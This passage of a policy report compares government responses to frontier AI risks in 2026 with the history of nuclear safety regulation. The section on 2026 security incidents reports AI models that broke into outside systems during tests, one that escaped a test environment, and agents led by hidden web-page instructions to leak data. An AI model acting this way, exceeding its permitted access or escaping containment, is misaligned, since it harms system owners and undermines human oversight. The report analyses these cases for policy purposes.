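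These measures protect people much better against some catastrophes than others. Disease surveillance and stocks of protective equipment would save lives in an engineered pandemic that began abroad, and manual controls would limit the damage from a bounded loss of control. None of these would help much against the strict kind of loss of control, from which no country could recover, and a country that refused to buy the model would still be affected.

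### Can resilience help a country compete?

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, written for the American research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that governments should also want resilience for competitive reasons. Jackson's premise is that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems, and that AI agents will make such systems more complex. On this view, a country's success with AI depends on the benefits minus the damage from accidents. Jackson compares developing advanced AI to a sprint and using it to a marathon, in which a country that lost the sprint can still overtake the winner if it suffers less damage from accidents. Jackson found that the American, Chinese and European strategies all discuss managing risk, but that none treats it as a source of national advantage.

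In Jackson's illustration, the follower's losses from AI damage are 5% lower than the leader's. This advantage grows with the size of the damage. Suppose AI brings each country 100 units of benefit a year, and the follower starts five years late. The figures are invented and ignore the leader's development spending.

| AI damage to the leader each year | Leader's net benefit | Follower's net benefit | When the follower's total overtakes the leader's |
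|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 90.5 | After 905 years |
| 50 | 50 | 52.5 | After 105 years |
| 95 | 5 | 9.75 | After about 10 years |
| 102 | −2 | 3.1 | Ahead from the start |

With a small advantage in resilience, the follower therefore wins the race only if AI does almost as much harm as good. Jackson accepts that resilience matters less when damage is low. The leader's development debts and a larger advantage in resilience would each help the follower catch up sooner, but the follower also has to pay for its precautions. In the third row, it loses its whole advantage if those precautions cost 4.75 units a year.

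The argument is still useful to a development-first government because it justifies backup systems and incident response without requiring ministers to give up their aim. These measures are also insurance, since nobody yet knows which row of the table will prove closest to the truth. The argument is weakest for the most extreme risks, because all of Jackson's scenarios stop short of a global catastrophe and a country gains no competitive advantage from preventing a disaster that would destroy its competitors too. Preventing such a disaster requires limits on the companies that train the models, which a country that imports those models can request but cannot impose alone.

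## What governments did after the AI security incidents of 2026

In 2026, the governments best placed to impose such limits had new reasons to consider them. One American company withheld an AI model from the public because it was so good at finding software flaws, and models from several companies broke into real computer systems. The United States briefly forced two frontier models off the market, but otherwise relied on voluntary arrangements that dealt mostly with cyberattacks. China's leader spoke openly about losing control of AI, while Chinese courts and agencies worked mainly on deepfakes and insecure AI agents.

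### From Mythos to the break-ins

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find vulnerabilities in software used around the world. An attacker can use such a flaw to break into a system, while a defender who finds it first can repair it. Anthropic therefore gave access only to a small group of partners, such as banks and large technology companies. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) describes how the US treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model.

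In July, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed four cases in which Claude models had entered outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and continued the task. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents. In August, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, escaped from a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

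None of these incidents did damage on the scale of a bounded loss of control, and they provide almost no evidence about biological misuse. The break-ins happened during training or testing, so a rule that applied only once a model went on sale would not have covered them.

### A withdrawn order and a signed one

President Trump was due to sign an order on advanced AI on 21 May, in front of technology executives. The draft invited developers to give the government up to 90 days' access to their most advanced models before release, though some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR. Trump called off the signing hours beforehand, telling reporters that the United States was leading China and he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". According to a Politico report relayed by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026), David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, had phoned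 to warn that the order would slow innovation and hurt the country in its race with China.

That was a fairly weak reason to reject a voluntary review. A review before release delays sales more than research, because a company can keep training its next model while officials test the last one. A ninety-day delay would still have mattered to companies competing for customers, and lost revenue eventually reduces research funding. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, describes a more serious fear in the industry, that a voluntary system will become mandatory.

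Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. It cut the maximum review from 90 days to 30, but Cooksey thought it was otherwise practically the same as the earlier version. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies and, if it does, may let the government examine it for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it. These partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, can use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers find them.

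The order rules out using this process to create a licensing requirement. The White House stressed that it was not overseeing all new models and said that doing so would chill free speech and innovation.

The NSA does not have to promote the AI industry, unlike the Commerce Department's testing centre, on which the 2025 Action Plan relied. But the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends that government-funded research centres check the results.

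A bigger limitation is that models qualify for review only on their cyber capability. A model that could guide a novice through making a biological virus but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

### Two models off the market

On 12 June, ten days after the administration signed an order that disclaimed licensing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter forbidding it to give any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models without a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the ban covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

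The government was reportedly concerned about jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, in return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. OpenAI also delayed the public launch of GPT-5.6 until 9 July at the government's request.

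This is the best evidence so far that a development-first government will stop a frontier model even when doing so slows growth. The department that stopped the model is also responsible for promoting American business. It acted on a suspected weakness, before any disaster, and got some safety commitments in return.

However, the letter is a poor model for a standing rule. The government published neither the order nor its reasons, so other companies could not tell what would lead to a similar order. Anthropic was also in a legal dispute with the Pentagon, and some observers suspected that the government had singled it out. A government that can stop models without stating its criteria can use that power to punish a company that has fallen out with the president, as well as to protect the public.

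Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies a 2018 export law as the most likely legal basis for the directive. The law lets the Commerce Department privately require a licence for activities that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. That power would suit a model that helps people make biological weapons, but it suits loss of control much less well, because a company could probably keep running a dangerous model internally, with American staff, without exporting anything.

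### A testing framework that nobody published

The June order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary testing framework. They finished on time, but the White House did not publish it. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official explained this by saying that the government does not have to broadcast a document just because it is unclassified.

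Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the framework based on accounts from people briefed on its contents. It covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. Officials from several parts of the administration share the review, so responsibility is less concentrated than it might have been under the NSA. The White House encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. A review that late would find dangers to customers, but it would be too late to stop an agent from escaping during training. Axios found in September that the final version also has no process for companies to publicly report incidents with unreleased models.

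The framework excludes all open models, including those from American companies, even though the weeks before release are the last chance to stop a dangerous one. The administration could defend the exclusion of Chinese models by arguing that a voluntary scheme would never attract their developers. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), called the framework the wrong tool for Chinese open models.

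Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations criticised the government for relying on "secret, voluntary rules", as Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored the proposed FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI so that the public can see and question its decisions. Critics also worry that companies inside the process get a head start, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

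The government has a good reason to classify its hacking tests. If it published them, developers could train models to pass them and attackers would learn which abilities to look for. But this doesn't justify hiding who reviews a model or what happens if it fails.

### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump signed an accord on "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI, at the White House. The heads of six companies signed it with him: OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Google, xAI and Meta. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

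1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and stop it from entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator tests the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

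The accord goes further than the June order by naming alignment and biological and chemical threats as well as cybersecurity, and by covering training, when some of the break-ins happened. If companies follow it, an outside auditor might notice that a test environment has an open connection to the internet.

The accord has no penalty for companies that don't comply. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. It sets no threshold at which a company must stop training, and no government body receives the auditor's findings. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a New York Times report from the same day that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An independent board committee is a sensible response to that problem,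 but its members still answer to shareholders, and the models of AI racing suggest that competitors will be tempted to break voluntary promises.

Sacks treated the accord as a success, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start". Sacks's view has some merit, because the six companies accepted common commitments far faster than Congress could have passed a law. Because they all signed, none could complain that it alone was giving up its lead. The accord also leaves room for its measures to become law later, and its value will probably depend on whether they do.

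### China's warnings about AI agents

Chinese agencies acted earlier, in response to the spread of the AI agent OpenClaw. In February, the industry ministry used its vulnerability database to warn of security risks in some versions. In March, the national computer emergency team explained how hidden instructions on a web page could make the agent leak data. The Ministry of State Security then published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", a play on the agent's nickname. The phrase drew more than a million views on one social network, according to AI Safety in China.

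The standards committee TC260 set up a working group on AI safety that month and later published a 90-page report on agents. The report identifies 11 threats and proposes eight standards, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. It mostly covers data leaks, unauthorised use of tools, and failures that spread from one system to another, but it also recommends limits on how independently agents can act.

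In May, the internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents. Developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. This phrase is more specific than the Five-Year Plan, but it could equally describe an agent that crashes a payment system or one that escapes its operators' control.

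President Xi Jinping was more direct at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July. In the English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he repeated the 2025 call for monitoring and emergency response, this time to "ensure that AI is always under human control". He also said that measures to prevent loss of control must keep improving. Chinese officials had long wanted AI to be "controllable", but a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* notes that the word can also mean political control or the use of domestic technology. The term for "loss of control" more clearly means that the AI system itself misbehaves.

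The speech might change what officials work on, but it did not create a duty to stop anything. The Supreme People's Court's September guidance on AI disputes dealt with everyday harms. Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) reports that AI providers can be liable if they learn that their systems have generated content that infringes someone's rights and do not act promptly. Other provisions cover cloned voices and unfair algorithmic pricing. According to its announcement, the court deliberately left out questions on which there was no consensus.

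Liability works well for such harms, because a company that expects to pay damages to its victims will take more care, but it works badly for catastrophes. Nobody would be left to sue after human extinction, and after a lesser catastrophe a company cannot pay more than it is worth. The threat of damages therefore gives a company worth $100 billion no more reason to prevent a $10 trillion disaster than a $100 billion one.

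China has done more to prepare tests for unfamiliar dangers. In February, the state think tank CAICT added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its safety benchmark. But the first results covered agents on personal devices, and the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new risks. The benchmark will protect people only once someone runs the tests and a regulator acts on the results.

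### Britain's proposal and Europe's powers

On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) proposes a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Britain will promote the compact during its G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

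Britain has few AI developers and would gain little by restricting them alone, so an international agreement is a sensible goal. The G20 is a reasonable place to seek one because it includes both the United States and China. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham indicated international principles should come before a British AI bill. The danger is that Britain will wait for the G20, whose members could easily take years to reach a weak agreement.

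The European Union's AI Act, which is binding, puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of South Korea's threshold. Companies can show compliance by following a code of practice that includes loss of control and chemical and biological weapons among the risks to assess. Since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of €1.5 billion, far more than South Korea's maximum.

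By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. It planned to open formal investigations of both as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Reuters (2026). But The Next Web (2026) reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the world's strictest AI law has the same gap as Washington's voluntary framework, because neither applies when a developer first finds out whether it can control a model.

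### The five tests applied to 2026

| Response | Names the catastrophe | Gives it an owner | Sets a trigger | Lets the owner stop activity | Pays for the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order and testing framework | No, only cyber and national security risks | NSA sets the threshold; several officials share the review | A secret cyber threshold, leading to a voluntary review | No | Only if agencies have the money |
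| US letter to Anthropic | Reasons not published | Commerce Department | None published | Yes, and it did | No |
| US accord | Biological threats and alignment | Each company | No | No outside body can | Left to the companies |
| China's new measures | Loss of control; biological misuse at most implicitly | Several agencies | No | Mainly through existing rules on public services | No stated budget |
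| Britain's proposed compact | Loss of control | A Cabinet committee for AI as a whole | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet |
| EU AI Act | Both, in the code of practice | European Commission | Yes, based on computing power | Yes, with a possible gap for research | Through the Commission's budget |

In 2026, governments became more willing to name loss of control as a risk, but hardly any created powers to deal with it. They acted most firmly on misuse and security breaches, while the measures that mentioned less familiar dangers were voluntary or not yet in effect. Biological misuse got the least attention, although forecasters make a stronger case for worrying about it.

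Governments can respond to a risk before they have seen harm from it. Trump signed the June order before OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed the break-ins. Officials were responding to Mythos's demonstrated capabilities, and they acted in less than two months. This is encouraging for biological risks, where a laboratory result could give the same kind of warning before anyone died.

However, hacking was an unusually easy case. Banks already knew what an attack would cost them, and the model that created the danger could also help them repair their software, so early access served both security and adoption. A test showing that a model helps novices make a biological virus would have no such commercial benefit, and the obvious response would be to withhold the model.

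### What eight months can settle

The lack of new laws by December proves little. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and did not gain its powers over general-purpose models until more than five years later. American and Chinese laws may also follow. In August, a Chinese diplomat said China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, though two articles in state media had argued in April that the time was not right.

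Voluntary measures can also end quickly. Trump repealed many of the previous administration's AI safeguards within hours of taking office in 2025, and a later president could abandon the accord just as easily.

The record does not show why governments concentrated on cyberattacks. They may have neglected less familiar dangers, or they may have correctly judged that hacking was the most urgent. One test would be how a government responds when its own testers report that a new model gives novices substantial help with a dangerous pathogen. If the government withholds the model as quickly as Commerce acted in June, the charge of neglect will look much weaker.

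No government has yet had to give up much growth, either. Commerce kept two models off the market for less than three weeks, and their developer could expect to sell them again once it had satisfied the government. No government in 2026 had to decide whether to block a model with a fault that nobody knew how to fix. Such a model might have to stay off the market for years, while its developer loses billions and its rivals catch up.

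## Nuclear power under governments that wanted it to grow

Nuclear regulators have long had to decide whether to keep a reactor with an unsolved safety problem idle, sometimes for years, while its owner loses billions. AI regulators have not yet faced such a choice. The United States, Japan and China all wanted nuclear power to grow, and all three had to guard against an accident that their engineers thought very unlikely. The American and Japanese governments at first made the same body responsible for both promoting the industry and keeping it safe, and both later regretted it. China stopped approving new reactors within days of an accident abroad, and later returned to building them faster than any other country.

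### One commission with two jobs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), until then mainly a weapons agency, to encourage a private nuclear industry and to protect the public from its hazards. Giving one body the duty to both promote an industry and regulate its safety is called a dual mandate. The government's reason for hurrying resembles today's arguments about AI. Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999*, found that the United States had no immediate need for power from reactors, but officials feared that the Soviet Union would get ahead in what one commissioner called a "nuclear power race".

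In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which produces more fuel than it consumes, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, reported that it did not have enough information to be sure the reactor would be safe there. The chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission had meanwhile told Congress he planned to attend the groundbreaking. In August the commissioners approved construction by three votes to one, on condition that the group settle the safety questions before it started the reactor. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted they would not ordinarily do this, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program".

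A conditional permit has some logic, since it leaves a second decision for later, but that decision comes after the company has spent most of its money, when refusal is hardest. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders et al., 2026) reports that the breeder eventually ran and that a cooling problem melted two of its 103 fuel assemblies. No radiation escaped. The panel had been right to want more information, although the accident did not seriously test the reactor's other layers of protection.

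In Walker's account, the commissioners thought safety was as important as growth but less urgent. They found it easier to assume that engineers would solve the safety problems than that companies would build reactors. A regulator can therefore favour growth without anyone acting in bad faith.

The government also limited what an accident could cost the industry. Private insurers would cover at most $60 million per reactor, and General Electric warned that it would stop work on a plant near Chicago without more protection. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government coverage and capped liability at the total of $560 million. An AEC study from the same year had estimated that a worst-case accident could cause up to $7 billion in property damage, about 12 times the cap. Companies thus had little financial reason to prevent damage above the cap.

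But Senator Clinton Anderson used the bill to obtain safety reforms that the AEC opposed. The reforms established the advisory committee in law, made its reactor reports public, and required public hearings. The AEC accepted them because it badly wanted the insurance. A legislature that wants growth can make the same kind of bargain whenever an industry asks for help.

### The dispute over emergency cooling

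American utilities bought four reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. The new designs went up to about 1,000 megawatts, although nobody had run a plant of more than about 200. Size mattered because nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down. If a large pipe broke and the emergency cooling also failed, the fuel in a big reactor could melt through the floor of the containment building, which was meant to keep radiation in. An Atomic Energy Commission task force conceded in 1967 that containment might not hold, so public safety now depended mainly on the emergency cooling.

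Engineers had little evidence that the emergency cooling would work. The AEC had planned a special reactor to test it, but moved money from that project to the breeder programme. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tried a much smaller experiment with an electrically heated core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. High steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90% of it flowed out through the same break without reaching the core.

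The tests showed that the methods for predicting an accident were unreliable, though the equipment differed too much from a real reactor to show that existing plants would fail. The AEC tried to keep the results from the public, and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it, while it wrote interim rules. The rules came out in June 1971 and limited how hot reactors could run. Some plants had to produce less power as a result, which shows that even a regulator with a dual mandate could impose costs on the industry.

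The secrecy did more damage than the test. The public hearings that followed took 135 days, before a board of AEC employees (Ford and Kendall, 1974). *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* (2019) records testimony by Daniel Ford, a critic of the agency, that many staff at its own laboratories disagreed with its official position. The final rule made small but important changes. Experiments in a working test reactor later suggested that the cooling systems were better than critics had feared, but by then many people no longer believed the agency.

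### Estimating the chance of a meltdown

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor, to estimate how likely a major reactor accident was and how much harm it would do. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes the task as mind-boggling because a reactor has thousands of safety components. The study was published in 1975, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over from the AEC, calls it the world's first full-scale probabilistic risk assessment.

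Such an assessment breaks a disaster that has never happened into smaller failures that engineers know more about. Suppose a main pipe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking in a given year, and the emergency cooling fails in 1 of every 100 attempts. If the two failures are independent, the yearly chance of both is

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 100,000

Now suppose that a tenth of pipe breaks come from earthquakes that also destroy the cooling system. The chance becomes

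1/1,000 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = about 1 in 9,200

In this invented example, one shared cause makes the accident about 11 times as likely. A real example came in 1975, when a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the seal around some cables while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment.

The NRC withdrew its approval of the study's executive summary, which had claimed that reactor accidents were less likely and less serious than fires or air crashes. But Longstreth and colleagues note that the study accurately pointed to the type of risk behind the later accident at Three Mile Island. Its method was more useful for finding weak points than for proving that the total risk was negligible.

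### Splitting the agency

Critics had long objected that the Atomic Energy Commission regulated the same industry it promoted, but it took an energy crisis to break the agency up. President Nixon wanted a new agency that would concentrate on licensing reactors, and presumably license them faster. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). From January 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission handled safety and a separate agency handled research and promotion. A government can therefore want an independent regulator partly because it wants the industry to grow.

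After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in 1979, a presidential commission found that "some of the old AEC promotional philosophy" remained in key NRC offices even after the AEC was split up. The NRC then stationed two inspectors at every plant, and it issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978.

American reactors ran at just over 60% of capacity in the 1980s and above 90% by 2000. Much of the improvement came from better maintenance and faster refuelling by the owners, so it does not prove that stricter oversight raises output. But it makes it hard to argue that this kind of oversight prevents an industry from performing well.

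The NRC was independent of any ministry but still subject to political pressure. In 1998 a senator threatened to cut its budget by a third unless it changed how it regulated. The agency responded with a system that ranks problems by their importance to safety, and both the industry and a prominent former critic praised it. Although the reform was good in this case, a senator could use the same threat to force a harmful change.

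### The benefits return to the mandate

Congress moved the NRC back towards promotion with the ADVANCE Act of July 2024. The act required a new mission statement under which regulation "does not unnecessarily limit" nuclear power or its benefits to society, the NRC reported. The new statement adds "enabling" the use of nuclear technology to a mission that had previously covered only protection, according to World Nuclear News' *US NRC adds 'enabling' focus to mission statement*.

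President Trump went further in May 2025. The White House's *Executive Order 14300* (2025) accuses the NRC of trying to "insulate Americans from the most remote risks" while ignoring the costs of doing so. It tells the agency to consider economic and national security benefits alongside safety, and to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. The aim is to raise American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large reactor.)

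These measures do not recreate the AEC, since the NRC still does not finance reactors or run a programme to build them. A rule it finalised in October 2026 lets companies use test results from military and Energy Department reactors, but they must still meet the NRC's own requirements (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). In November the agency announced that its advisory committee would concentrate on novel designs and important safety questions (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). This change seems reasonable, since Longstreth and colleagues recommend much the same and a design as new as the 1956 breeder would still go to the committee.

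The fixed deadline is a greater worry. If a safety question takes 24 months to answer, an 18-month limit forces officials either to refuse a reactor that may be safe or to approve one that may not be. Judging by the order, the president would almost certainly mind the refusal of a safe reactor more. He has also fired an NRC commissioner, which could discourage the others from refusing anything. Longstreth and colleagues, who want more nuclear power, warn that so much change at once could slow the agency down and make it lose the public's confidence.

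### Japan: a regulator inside the growth ministry

Japan expanded nuclear power after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and by early 2011 it had 54 reactors that supplied more than a quarter of its electricity. Their regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and a tsunami then flooded most of the backup generators. Three reactors melted down and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. Parliament appointed an independent inquiry. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the plant's owner.

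NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, though the main buildings stood only about 10 metres above the sea. NISA knew that the company had not prepared, but never gave it specific instructions. NISA also let TEPCO postpone its deadline for checking the plant against new earthquake standards from June 2009 to January 2016.

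NISA and TEPCO both used low probability as a reason to do nothing. NISA told companies they need not plan for a total loss of power because it was unlikely, then asked the companies to write the justification. TEPCO relied on a biased calculation to dismiss large tsunamis, but also argued that such calculations were too uncertain to justify spending money on defences. The government had left preparations for severe accidents to the companies since at least 1991, and some of the emergency equipment was weaker than the equipment for normal operation.

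The inquiry's chairman attributed the fundamental causes to Japanese culture, including a reluctance to question authority. This explanation is less convincing than the inquiry's findings about institutions, because American officials also played down awkward safety evidence when they had a dual mandate.

In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which has no duty to promote nuclear power and is attached to the environment ministry. Existing reactors had to meet the new regulator's standards before they could restart. In 2024 the regulator refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because the owner could not rule out an active fault underneath, the first refusal under the new rules.

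### What weak control cost Japan

Japan's other reactors closed one after another for inspection, and from September 2013 to August 2015 none was running. The economy ministry estimated that replacing their power with imported fuel cost an extra ¥3.6 trillion in the 2013 financial year, about 0.7% of GDP, and roughly ¥9 trillion over the first three years. In 2016 it estimated that compensation, clean-up and dismantling the plant would cost ¥21.5 trillion.

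Together these costs come to about ¥30 trillion. Suppose that watertight generator rooms and a higher sea wall would have cost ¥100 billion, an invented figure, and would have prevented the accident. They would have paid for themselves if the chance of such a tsunami during the plant's remaining life was above

¥100 billion ÷ ¥30 trillion = 1 in 300

A ministry that cared only about growth should have insisted on them.

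However, Japan chose to keep undamaged reactors closed for years after the tsunami. The economists Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi estimated that the resulting rise in electricity prices led people to heat their homes less, causing at least 1,280 extra deaths in 21 cities between 2011 and 2014. The government has attributed one death to radiation from the accident, though the evacuation killed many frail people. Japan may well have been too lax before 2011 and too strict afterwards. The first mistake contributed to the second, because a public that had just learned how its regulator behaved had little reason to believe that any reactor was safe.

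### China's halt and return

When the tsunami struck, China had 13 reactors with a capacity of about 11 gigawatts and was building at least 25 more, the largest programme in the world. Its official target, set in 2007, was 40 gigawatts by 2020, and officials were discussing 70 or more.

On 16 March 2011, five days after the earthquake, China's cabinet suspended approvals of new plants and ordered safety inspections of every reactor in operation or under construction. Most construction continued, and approvals resumed in October 2012. New reactors now had to meet the latest international safety standards, and the government would allow only a few projects, all on the coast, before the end of 2015. The new target for 2020 was 58 gigawatts, well below the figures under discussion before the accident but above the 2007 target.

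The freeze on inland plants lasted much longer. Developers had already begun preparing sites in Hunan, Hubei and Jiangxi. Critics feared that a drought could leave reactors short of cooling water, or that an accident could contaminate the Yangtze, on which hundreds of millions of people depend. Construction had not started on any of the three plants by the end of 2025.

Growth resumed on the coast. Capacity reached about 50 gigawatts in 2020, short of the target, and about 61 by the end of 2024. The government approved ten reactors in 2022, ten in 2023, 11 in 2024 and ten in 2025.

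This is a good example of a hard constraint within a growth plan. The government ruled out certain places and older designs, then built quickly everywhere else. But the country's leaders chose the halt without any rule requiring it. Leaders can make such political decisions very quickly, but companies and the public then have little idea of what would lead to the next one.

China's record without a severe accident also does not show that its controls are strong enough. Fifty reactors running for ten years have a 95% chance of avoiding a severe accident if the risk is 1 in 10,000 per reactor each year, and still a 61% chance if the risk is ten times as high.

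### Did safety rules stifle the industry?

Trump charged in his order that excessive caution about nuclear power has done harm, because other fuels also kill people. The comparison with coal strongly supports this. Markandya and Wilkinson estimated in 2007 that air pollution and accidents from coal power in Europe caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, compared with fewer than 0.1 for nuclear power. A one-gigawatt reactor running 90% of the time produces about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year, so replacing coal with it would prevent nearly 200 deaths a year. If coal made up for all eight gigawatts by which China missed its 2020 target, the shortfall caused about 1,500 deaths a year. However, part of that shortfall was due to construction problems rather than the halt.

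Regulation slowed American plants. The average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970, according to Longstreth and colleagues, though Walker gives a smaller increase, to just over 18 months. At Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, the first reactor took six years to go from construction permit to operating licence. The second, still unfinished when the rules changed after the Three Mile Island accident, took 13 years. The NRC's own inspector general also found in 1997 that strict enforcement of every requirement had drawn attention to matters of little importance for safety.

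Other evidence suggests that regulation was only one cause of the decline. Orders for new reactors had slowed before Three Mile Island. When interest revived in the 2000s, the NRC's budget grew from $669 million in 2005 to more than $1 billion in 2010, and utilities applied to build 28 reactors. Most of these plans collapsed as shale gas became cheap and electricity demand grew more slowly. Only two of the reactors, both in Georgia, have entered service. In a 2020 study, Eash-Gates and colleagues found that factors such as the supervision of labour accounted for more than half of the increase in construction costs between 1976 and 1987. Some of that supervision was a response to safety rules, so the causes are hard to separate completely.

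The charge is therefore partly right. Rules that add years of delay but very little safety can lead to deaths, and a regulator should have to count those deaths. This supports dropping low-value requirements, as the NRC began to do in 2000, but not ignoring a known tsunami risk. The Fukushima accident also did far more to close reactors than any safety rules had.

### The three countries on the five tests

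| Regime | Names the catastrophe | Gives it an owner | Sets a trigger | Lets the owner stop activity | Pays for the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1954–74 | Yes | The AEC, which also promoted the industry | Yes, licensing, but with conditional permits | Yes, though it was reluctant | Partly; it diverted money from safety tests |
| United States since 1975 | Yes | The NRC | Yes, licensing and graded inspection findings | Yes, now under deadlines | Yes, but open to political threats |
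| Japan before the accident | Played down | NISA, inside the promoting ministry | Weak; severe-accident measures were voluntary | On paper | Too little expertise |
| Japan since 2012 | Yes | The Nuclear Regulation Authority | Yes, standards that old plants must also meet | Yes, and it has done so | Yes |
| China since 2011 | Yes | A regulator in the environment ministry, with the cabinet above it | Yes for licensing, none for the 2011 halt | Yes, and the cabinet has done so | Yes |

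Both regimes with a dual mandate had a responsible body with legal powers. They failed mainly because the people who held those powers had reasons not to use them.

### What carries over to AI

America's AI testing centre is part of the Commerce Department, much as NISA was part of Japan's economy ministry. A separate agency with secure funding would find it easier to report bad news, though separation alone would not be enough, since the habit of promoting nuclear power outlived the AEC. Publishing the agency's main conclusions would help too. Once the law made the advisory committee's reports on reactors public, the AEC could no longer keep such warnings to itself. Japan's reliance on voluntary preparations is also a reason to worry about the White House accord, which leaves AI companies to police themselves.

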